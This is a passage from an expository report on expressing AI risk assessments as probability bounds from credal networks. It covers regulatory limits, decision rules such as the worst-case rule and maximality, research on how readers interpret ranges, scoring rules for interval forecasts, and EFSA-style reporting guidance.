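Whether the regulator limits the upper or the lower bound on risk also affects the developer's incentives. A limit on the upper bound gives the developer a reason to fund research that could narrow the bounds, but also a reason to submit intervals that are too narrow. A limit on the lower bound rewards the developer for leaving questions unanswered, since wide intervals keep the lower bound down. In either case, the regulator should not leave the choice of intervals to the developer alone.

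Limits on the lower bound and limits on the upper bound both fail in extreme cases. If the imprecise Dirichlet model gives one necessary step in an unprecedented catastrophe a lower probability of zero, the catastrophe's lower bound is also zero, and a limit on that bound could never prevent it. If nobody can defend a limit on the probability of harm through routes the model leaves out, the upper bound is 1 and no system will pass.

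For severe and irreversible harm, a limit on the upper bound of its probability seems the better starting point, because the developer knows the most about the system and can study it most easily. But the regulator then has to accept some defensible limit on how much risk the model leaves out.

### Which study would settle the case

The bounds also show which research could change the decision. The table gives the upper bound on harm if a study of one input produced the most reassuring result within its range and the ranges of the other inputs stayed the same.

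| Finding | Upper bound on serious harm |
|---|---|
| A breach (B) has a probability of 0.05 | 0.0094 |
| Harm after a breach has a probability of 0.02 if the model is capable | 0.010 |
| The capability (C) has a probability of 0.1 | 0.024 |
| The evaluation raises no flag | 0.070 |
| Harm after a breach has a probability of 0.001 if the model is not capable | 0.090 |

Evidence that the breach probability is at most 0.05 brings the upper bound on the risk within the limit, since 0.05 × (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02) = 0.0094. A bound of up to about 0.053 would be enough. The second finding only just meets the limit, and the others leave the upper bound well above it. Even a clean result from the evaluation leaves the upper bound at seven times the limit.

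In the earlier table of exact inputs, learning the breach probability narrowed the bounds about as much as learning the probability that a capable model causes harm after a breach. Here the breach probability is the better one to study, because it is the only input that could bring the upper bound below the limit by itself. Two weaker findings would also be enough together, because the upper bound would be 0.0068 if both probabilities were at most 0.1.

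It is much harder to prove that the risk is too high, because even the most alarming finding on a single input raises the lower bound only to about 0.0015. If opponents of release had the burden of proof, they would need at least two alarming findings, such as a breach probability of 0.5 together with a harm probability of 0.3 for a capable model.

The bounds don't show whether a study is likely to succeed. A breach probability of 0.05 is the lowest value in the original range, so the safeguards would have to be as good as anyone thought possible. The amount of testing also depends on what B means. If only one serious misuser will try, testers must fail 38 times to bring the upper probability of a breach down to 0.05 under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2. If a hundred misusers will try once each and one success is enough, testers must fail about 3,850 times. Both figures assume that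 the misusers are no more skilled than the testers.

### Means, bounds and official limits

Nuclear regulators have long compared uncertain calculations with numerical limits. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to reactor licences, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares mean values, calculated from distributions over the uncertain inputs, with numerical guidelines. It separately asks for an analysis of the uncertainty. Comparing the mean with the guideline gives a definite answer, and the separate analysis can show that the answer depends on a doubtful assumption.

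A mean risk depends on the distributions chosen for the inputs, and someone has to justify those choices. In the running example, drawing every input uniformly from its range gave a mean risk of about 0.017, which is above the limit of 0.01, while the point estimate of 0.0074 is below it. Other distributions over the same ranges could put the mean almost anywhere between the two bounds.

Nuclear engineers can base many of their distributions on records of component failures and can largely identify in advance how a reactor may fail. Modellers of frontier AI mostly lack both advantages, so a limit on the mean is easier to defend for a reactor than for an AI model. In some cases, a limit on the mean and a limit on the upper bound lead to the same decision. At Sizewell B, both bounds on the risk of exposed fuel were below one in a million, so any mean within them would have met that limit too.

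The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves the choice more open. Jackson and colleagues report that it calls for providers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to model and estimate systemic risks, but does not define those methods. They found no consensus on what the methods are. California's SB 53 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit also recommend risk assessments but largely leave the method to others.

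The phrase "state of the art" leaves open whether a developer should submit a point estimate of 0.0074, a mean of 0.017 or bounds of 0.000145 and 0.094. A developer free to choose would prefer a figure that meets the limit. Any numerical limit should therefore specify whether it applies to a point estimate, a mean or an upper bound, and who has to justify the inputs. The same applies to quantitative thresholds based on Bayesian networks, such as those Jackson and colleagues proposed for cyber threats.

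### Two bets and a sure gain

Elga argues that no rule for imprecise probabilities is acceptable for a perfectly rational person. He imagines two bets, offered one straight after the other:

- The bet against rain wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains.
- The bet on rain wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.

Suppose a person is offered two bets, one after the other. The bet against rain wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the bet on rain has the opposite payoffs. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 whatever the weather. A person with an exact probability of rain will accept at least one, because the bet against rain is attractive below 0.6 and the bet on rain is attractive above 0.4. If the person's probability instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected payoff is between −$5 and $12.50 for the bet against rain and between −$7.50 and $10 for the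 bet on rain. E-admissibility and maximality permit refusing either bet, so they seem to permit refusing both and giving up a certain $5. Elga considers refusing both irrational, because the person knows in advance that both bets are coming, learns nothing between them and cares only about money.

Elga then rejects several ways of preventing the double refusal:

- **Using the midpoint.** The person could bet as if the probability of rain were exactly 0.45. But if the evidence is too vague to justify an exact probability, it is also too vague to justify exact betting odds.
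- **Narrowing the interval.** Refusing the bet against rain could narrow the interval to 0.6 to 0.8, so that the person then accepts the bet on rain. But a refusal is not evidence about the weather.
- **Following a plan.** The person could refuse the first bet with a plan to accept the second. But when the second bet comes, its payoffs are the same as if the first had never existed, and someone who cares only about money has no reason to keep to the plan.
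- **Judging the whole sequence.** The two refusals could be irrational together even if each is acceptable by itself. Elga objects that this also makes the second choice depend on a past offer that no longer affects any payoff.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that his argument fails against the worst-case rule. A person who follows the rule can foresee that if she accepts the bet against rain, she will also accept the bet on rain, because the pair guarantees $5, and that if she refuses the first, she will refuse the second and gain nothing. She therefore accepts both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also finds that some imprecise rules, though not all, satisfy a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement. Sud defends a rule that answers Elga's argument but describes a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid.

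Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, question the requirement itself, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both bets, and argue that similar reasoning would rule out goods that nobody can compare. The encyclopedia adds that a lack of good decision rules would not make sets of probabilities a bad description of belief. That defence helps philosophers more than regulators, who want to use the description to make decisions.

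James Joyce compares a credal set to a committee, an image he credits to Elga, and the comparison helps explain how the double refusal can happen. Every member would accept at least one of the two bets, but some object to the first and others to the second, so a committee that needs unanimity to act can refuse both. If the members voted on the two bets as a package, they would all prefer accepting both to refusing both.

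A regulator can make the same mistake by taking related decisions separately. Suppose releasing a model would gain $25 million if the model lacks the dangerous capability and lose $20 million if it has it, while a cyber-defence programme would lose $20 million if the model lacks the capability and gain $25 million if it has it. With P(C) between 0.1 and 0.6, the lowest expected payoff of each option is negative. Two offices that separately apply the worst-case rule would refuse both, although together the options guarantee a gain of $5 million. Elga's argument fails against the worst-case rule only if someone considers both decisions together.

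The remedy is to assess related decisions together and commit to a plan. Elga's objection to plans depends on the decision maker caring only about money and losing nothing by changing course. Regulators usually lose something, because companies rely on published policies and courts may ask why an agency departed from one. His argument therefore gives regulators a good reason to coordinate their decisions but only a weak one to replace bounds with exact probabilities.

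### Paying to avoid a free test

The worst-case rule can also require someone to pay to avoid relevant information, a more practical problem that Elga also notes in his correction. With exact probabilities, Good's theorem rules this out. A person who learns the result of a free test can choose the best option for each result, and the average payoff of those choices is at least as high as that of the best single choice made without the test.

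Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* how the theorem fails for sets of probabilities. In their example, two urns contain ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

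Before learning which urn the coin selected, the person assigns black a probability of exactly 0.5, so the bet has an expected payoff of 1. Learning the urn dilates that probability to the whole range from 0 to 1, so the expected payoff ranges from −1 to 3. Someone who follows the worst-case rule would now refuse the bet and receive nothing. If she foresees this, she would pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning the urn.

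The same thing can happen with an AI evaluation. Suppose a regulator faces the choice in the table of deploy, delay and restrict, with P(C) exactly 0.3, and can first run the poor evaluation from the discussion of dilation, which flags a capable model with probability 0.2 to 0.9 and any other model with probability 0.05 to 0.4. Without the evaluation, the regulator would deploy, for an expected payoff of $30 million. With it, a regulator following the worst-case rule would restrict after a flag and deploy otherwise. The lowest expected payoff of running the evaluation is then $20.7 million, so under this rule the regulator would pay up to $9.3 million not to see the result.

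The more accurate evaluation from the running example avoids this problem. The worst-case rule then selects delay after a flag and deployment otherwise, and the lowest expected payoff of testing rises to $37.8 million. The regulator would therefore benefit from measuring an evaluation's error rates before relying on it.

Bradley and Steele recommend maximality instead. It sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence, but they prove that it never requires this. Good's theorem still applies to each distribution in the set, and maximality always permits the choices that would be best under that distribution after each result. So under every distribution, at least one way the person might respond to the evidence is at least as good as avoiding it. Bradley and Steele conclude that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better.

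A public regulator would find it hard to accept a decision rule that even permits it to avoid relevant evidence. A requirement to run certain evaluations and publish the results removes that option under any decision rule. The regulator can also fix its response to each result in advance. In the example with the poor evaluation, a plan to deploy regardless of the result still has an expected payoff of $30 million, so seeing the result can do no harm if the regulator keeps to the plan. But ignoring a flag would be very hard to defend in public. If the best plan is to ignore the result, the regulator should ask for a better evaluation before deciding.

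## Whether intervals inform readers better than single numbers

Reporting a risk as an interval is more honest than using a single number if the interval matches what the analyst knows, if readers understand it as the analyst does, and if later events can show that the analyst was wrong. Psychologists and forecasters have tested each condition. Most of their experiments used familiar quantities such as unemployment figures, so the results apply only partly to bounds on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

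### What a probability range means

A forecaster who puts a risk at "10% to 30%" could mean several things. Guidance from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, defines the range as the values an expert's probability might take if the expert spent more time specifying it exactly (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018, *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*). *Ranges of probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets it as the values the forecaster's probability might take after new evidence. These interpretations differ even for a fair coin. More thought would leave the probability of heads at 0.5, but seeing how the coin landed would change it to 0 or 1.

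The bounds from a credal network show the range of probabilities that the graph and the credal sets allow. An analyst who reports bounds of 0.000145 to 0.094 for serious harm has to explain that they don't predict where more thought or evidence would lead, because readers can't tell this from the figures. The bounds also don't distinguish the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it, which Lohn would ask experts to state separately.

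### Ranges that are too narrow

People's stated ranges contain the truth much less often than they expect. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for 95% ranges on 42 general-knowledge quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest. The ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the typical participant would have had to make every range 17 times wider, and the best participant 5 times wider.

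Another group answered the same questions with a best guess and a plus-or-minus error, with no required level of confidence. Their ranges were about as wide as those of the group asked for 95% confidence, so asking for 95% made little difference to the width. The widths were still informative, because people gave wider ranges where their errors were larger. In the 95% group, the average correlation between width and error was 0.76.

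Experts answering questions in their own field may do better, but a similar shortfall would badly weaken a model built from their ranges. With independent inputs, if each range contained the truth only 43% of the time, the chance that all 14 ranges in the ransomware model did so would fall from 23% to less than 1 in 100,000. The bounds on the yearly loss might still contain the true loss, because an input above its range can offset another below its range, but nobody could rely on that happening.

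Estimators may give narrow ranges partly because their audience prefers them. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports an experiment in which people compared two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Although they knew the correct answer was 159, 90% preferred the narrow range, which excluded it. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people trade accuracy for informativeness, and that estimators respond to this preference. Estimators get credit for a precise answer before they face any penalty for a wrong one.

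This pressure is strongest on people who know least. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with little knowledge often gave a narrower answer than their own confidence justified, even when they could choose any width. They could avoid the conflict if "don't know" was an available answer. A questionnaire that requires a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess for every input doesn't allow that answer. An analyst building a credal network can allow it, because a vacuous credal set is a valid input.

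### What exact figures add

The best evidence for precise probabilities comes from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded almost 900,000 forecasts to coarser scales, including the verbal grades that intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons.

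A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term does not depend on the report. The second is the expected penalty for reporting something other than q, so the forecaster does best by reporting q exactly. Rounding 0.85 to 0.75, the middle of Kent's "probable" grade, adds 0.01 to the expected penalty.

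For rare catastrophes, this score barely penalizes errors that matter. If the true probability is 0.001, reporting 0.01 worsens the expected score by only 0.00008, but it raises the estimated expected loss from a $10 billion disaster from $10 million to $100 million. Finding out which figure is right would also take many cases. Among 300 independent events with a probability of 0.01 each, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If each has a probability of 0.001, the chance is still 26%. Forecasters in the tournament could improve by checking their answers against known outcomes. They cannot do this for AI catastrophes, so the tournament does not show that anyone can distinguish 0.001 from 0.01 for such events.

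Rounding also differs from reporting an interval because it replaces one exact figure with another and leaves out the forecaster's doubt. A forecaster who gives a range and a central figure reports both the best estimate and the doubt about it. The tournament is therefore evidence against discarding a skilled forecaster's best estimate, but not against adding bounds to it.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested the concern that decision-makers will take exact probabilities to be more scientific than they are. In their experiments, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information than those who received words. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker estimators.

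### How readers respond to a range

Scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In one version, participants read that the United Kingdom had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. Others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower, but not by how much.

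The table combines the four online experiments. It gives the change, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw no mention of uncertainty.

| Measure | Numerical range with an estimate | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

A range therefore made people notice the uncertainty with little loss of trust. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as slightly more uncertain and did not affect their trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) repeated the test internationally in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, with 10,519 people and statistics on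 COVID-19. Ranges again slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

Other results are less encouraging for credal networks. Halving or doubling the range for unemployment did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. They may have had no way to judge whether a range of 142,000 people was wide. A factor of 650 between the bounds on a risk would be harder to overlook, but the analyst should still explain how unusual it is.

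Readers also put less trust in a range without a central estimate, which is what a credal network produces. In a news story reporting that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, adding a range of 17,000 to 215,000 left trust in the number unchanged, but giving the range alone reduced trust by about a third of a standard deviation. The missing estimate may not fully explain the drop, because "116,000 (±99,000)" also reduced trust.

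### What readers see inside a range

A credal set does not specify which of its values are more likely, but readers tend to make their own assumptions. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) reviewed the experiments for EFSA in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Most readers given only a range thought either that all its values were equally likely or that the middle was most likely. About one in ten thought the ends were most likely. In another study, 22% of people given a range of risks focused on the highest figure.

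According to Smithson's *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (2015), the midpoint of an interval is conventionally taken as the best estimate. For serious harm in the four-variable network, the midpoint is 0.047, more than six times the original estimate of 0.0074. When the bounds differ by orders of magnitude, the midpoint is close to half the upper bound, and the lower bound barely affects it.

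Readers also judge which values in a range are most likely in ways that suit their views. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found this in two studies. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people who accepted climate change tended to think the middle or upper values in a range of future warming were most likely. Those who accepted it less tended to think all values were equally likely, or the lower ones more likely. Differences in numerical skill did not explain the effect.

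Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern for trust. People's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted a migration figure, but not how they responded to a range around it. The two findings are compatible, since people can trust a range equally and still disagree about which part of it to believe. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, found that Americans read a data table more accurately when it suited their politics. People with better numerical skills read the table more accurately whether or not it suited their politics.

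Bounds on AI risk leave a lot of room for this kind of reading. Someone who fears AI can take the upper bound, 0.094, as the answer, and a sceptic can take the lower bound, 0.000145. Dieckmann and colleagues weakened the effect by making the correct interpretation clear, in one case with a graph of the distribution. A credal network has no distribution to graph, but the analyst can list the assumptions behind each bound, so that a reader who favours one bound can see what else they would have to believe. Whether this works as well as a graph is an open question.

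In one experiment that Hart and colleagues describe, people took a lower bound of zero, compared with one in 10 million, as a sign that the government could be wrong and the true risk higher. The effect was small, but it matters here because the imprecise Dirichlet model gives a lower bound of zero for an unprecedented catastrophe. The report should explain that this bound reflects a lack of past cases and is not a claim of safety.

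### Scoring a range

A probability forecast of 0 to 1 can never be wrong, because it is consistent with any outcome. Wide ranges also protect a forecaster's reputation. In *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic gave people mock intelligence reports. According to Hart and colleagues, people judging in hindsight found a source more credible if it had given a range instead of a single probability.

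The obvious ways to extend the Brier score to ranges do not solve the problem. A judge could score a range by the value closest to the outcome or by the value furthest from it. For the three forecasts below, each forecast's scores are the same whether or not the event happens.

| Forecast | Score of the closest value | Score of the furthest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
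| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

If an interval is scored by its value closest to the outcome, anyone who always says "0 to 1" gets a perfect score, but scoring it by the value furthest from the outcome gives a forecaster who knows nothing an incentive to say exactly 0.5.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no score that consists of a single number makes it strictly best for every forecaster to report their true lower and upper probabilities. They also found a partial solution that uses several scores in order of priority, with later scores only breaking ties. It works for forecasters who choose their reports by the worst-case rule, or by a version of E-admissibility that uses the worst-case rule to choose among the remaining options.

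In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) have the decision-maker first announce how they might turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging or by taking the worst case. Choosing among these methods at random then gives the forecaster a reason to report the whole range truthfully. This might suit a regulator who commissions many forecasts, but it still requires outcomes to score the forecasts against.

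Large groups of forecasts are easier to check. If a forecaster gives each of 200 independent events a probability of 0.1 to 0.3, and 120 of them happen, the ranges were almost certainly wrong. Ranges for measurable quantities are easier still, provided the forecaster states a level of confidence. For a range with confidence 1 − a, a standard penalty is

width + (2/a) × (distance by which the range misses the truth)

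For the United Nations question, "140 to 150" has a width of 10 and misses the correct answer by 9, while "50 to 300" has a width of 250 and contains it. At 95% confidence, the narrow range gets a penalty of 370 and the wide range 250, so the wide range is better. At 50% confidence, the penalties are 46 and 250, and the narrow range is much better. The estimates came without a stated confidence, so Yaniv and Foster's participants were not necessarily unreasonable to prefer the narrow range.

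Nobody can score an AI risk model's bounds on a catastrophe that has never happened, but some of the model's inputs, such as the number of successful ransomware attacks, can be measured within a year or two. If a modeller published dated ranges for those inputs, others could check whether that modeller's ranges are usually too narrow.

### The record of AI forecasts

Most AI forecasts scored so far are single figures. Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100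 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

Averaging forecasts cannot remove errors that are all in the same direction. A range from the superforecasters' forecasts to the company leaders' would probably have included more of the outcomes than a range based on superforecasters alone. But these results compare single forecasts with outcomes, so they do not show how often an individual forecaster's stated range contained the outcome.

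In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly. These forecasts have not yet been tested against outcomes, and the medians do not show how widely the experts' estimates varied or how unsure each expert was.

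Some of the institute's questions do produce ranges. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. This gives a 50% range of 2028 to 2034, which later events can test. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the company had already released the models, so a careful definition of the event mattered as much as the width of the range.

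Other surveys report only a lower or an upper limit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if current practices continue. The survey does not show how these risks are related, so the chance of at least one catastrophe could be little more than 10% if they all tend to happen together, or about 85% or more if they are independent. Readers may also misjudge the individual risks, because experiments reviewed by Hart and colleagues show that people who read "more than 30%" usually imagine a figure close to 30%.

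### Official guidance on reporting bounds

EFSA's guidance treats intervals as a normal way for experts to report a probability they cannot give exactly. Analysts can carry these intervals through a model without assuming independence. In Benford and colleagues' example, the chance that the concentration of a substance in food exceeds 10 mg/kg is below 10%, and the chance that someone eats more than 0.2 kg of the food a day is below 5%. The person's intake can exceed 2 mg a day only if at least one of these happens, so the chance of an intake above 2 mg is below 15%, however the two are related.

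EFSA requires a probability for any range around a quantity, because the range has no defined meaning without one. This applies to the ransomware model's bounds on the yearly loss, though not to bounds on the probability of an event, such as serious harm. The same method can provide the probability for the loss bounds. Each of the 14 inputs has a 5% probability of exceeding its upper value. The loss can exceed the unconstrained upper bound of $45 billion only if at least one input exceeds its upper value, so the probability that the loss exceeds the bound is at most 70%, which is a very weak guarantee for such a high figure. Constraining the model with records of past attacks lowered the upper bound to $8.9 billion. This bound uses the experts' ranges only for the number of gangs and the three inputs to the damage, so the loss exceeds it with a probability of at most 20%, plus the chance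 that a gang succeeds more than 60 times a year.

If experts cannot rule out any part of the scale from 0% to 100%, EFSA has them report the result as "inconclusive". They must also list any uncertainty they could not quantify and state their assumptions about it. They may not call it small or negligible, because an expert who can defend that judgement can also include it in the probability. Under the same rule, AI risk modellers could not call missing attack routes unlikely and then leave them out of the bounds.

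Hart and colleagues also advise communicators to put numbers before words, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", and to give both ends of a range. They suggest considering a central estimate, so that readers do not focus on one end, but advise against calling it the "best" estimate. EFSA's panels follow this approach. For example, *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, which assesses the risk of mad cow disease, gives the numerical range before the verbal label.

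Some of this advice works poorly for rare catastrophes. For the general public, Hart and colleagues recommend stating how certain the more likely outcome is. The bounds on serious harm would then be reported as "90.6% to 99.99% certain that no serious harm will occur", which makes it hard to see that the upper bound on the probability of harm is 650 times the lower. EFSA's lowest verbal grade, "almost impossible", covers 0% to 1%, so it applies both to a risk just within the regulator's limit of 1 in 100 and to the risk of exposed fuel at Sizewell B. A report on catastrophic risk should give the probability of harm and use finer grades.

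With those changes, a report on the four-variable network might contain the following:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | Serious harm, with the kind of harm and the period defined, if the developer releases the model unchanged |
| Bounds | 0.014% to 9.4% |
| Central estimate | 0.74%, if the analyst can defend the original exact inputs |
| Assumptions | The capability does not make a breach more likely, a flag does not change the safeguards, harm requires a breach, and each input can take any value in its range whatever the others are |
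| Most important inputs | The probability of a breach, and the probability of harm after a breach if the model is capable |
| Not included | Harm by any other route, with no judgement about its size |

The analyst should round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so that rounding never excludes a value the model allows. The analyst should also list the combination of inputs that produces each bound.

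The central estimate is the hardest item to justify. The analyst has to explain in the report how they obtained it, because averaging over the input ranges gave about 1.7% instead of 0.74%. If nobody can defend a single value for one of the inputs, the analyst should omit the central estimate and name that input, instead of letting readers settle on the midpoint.
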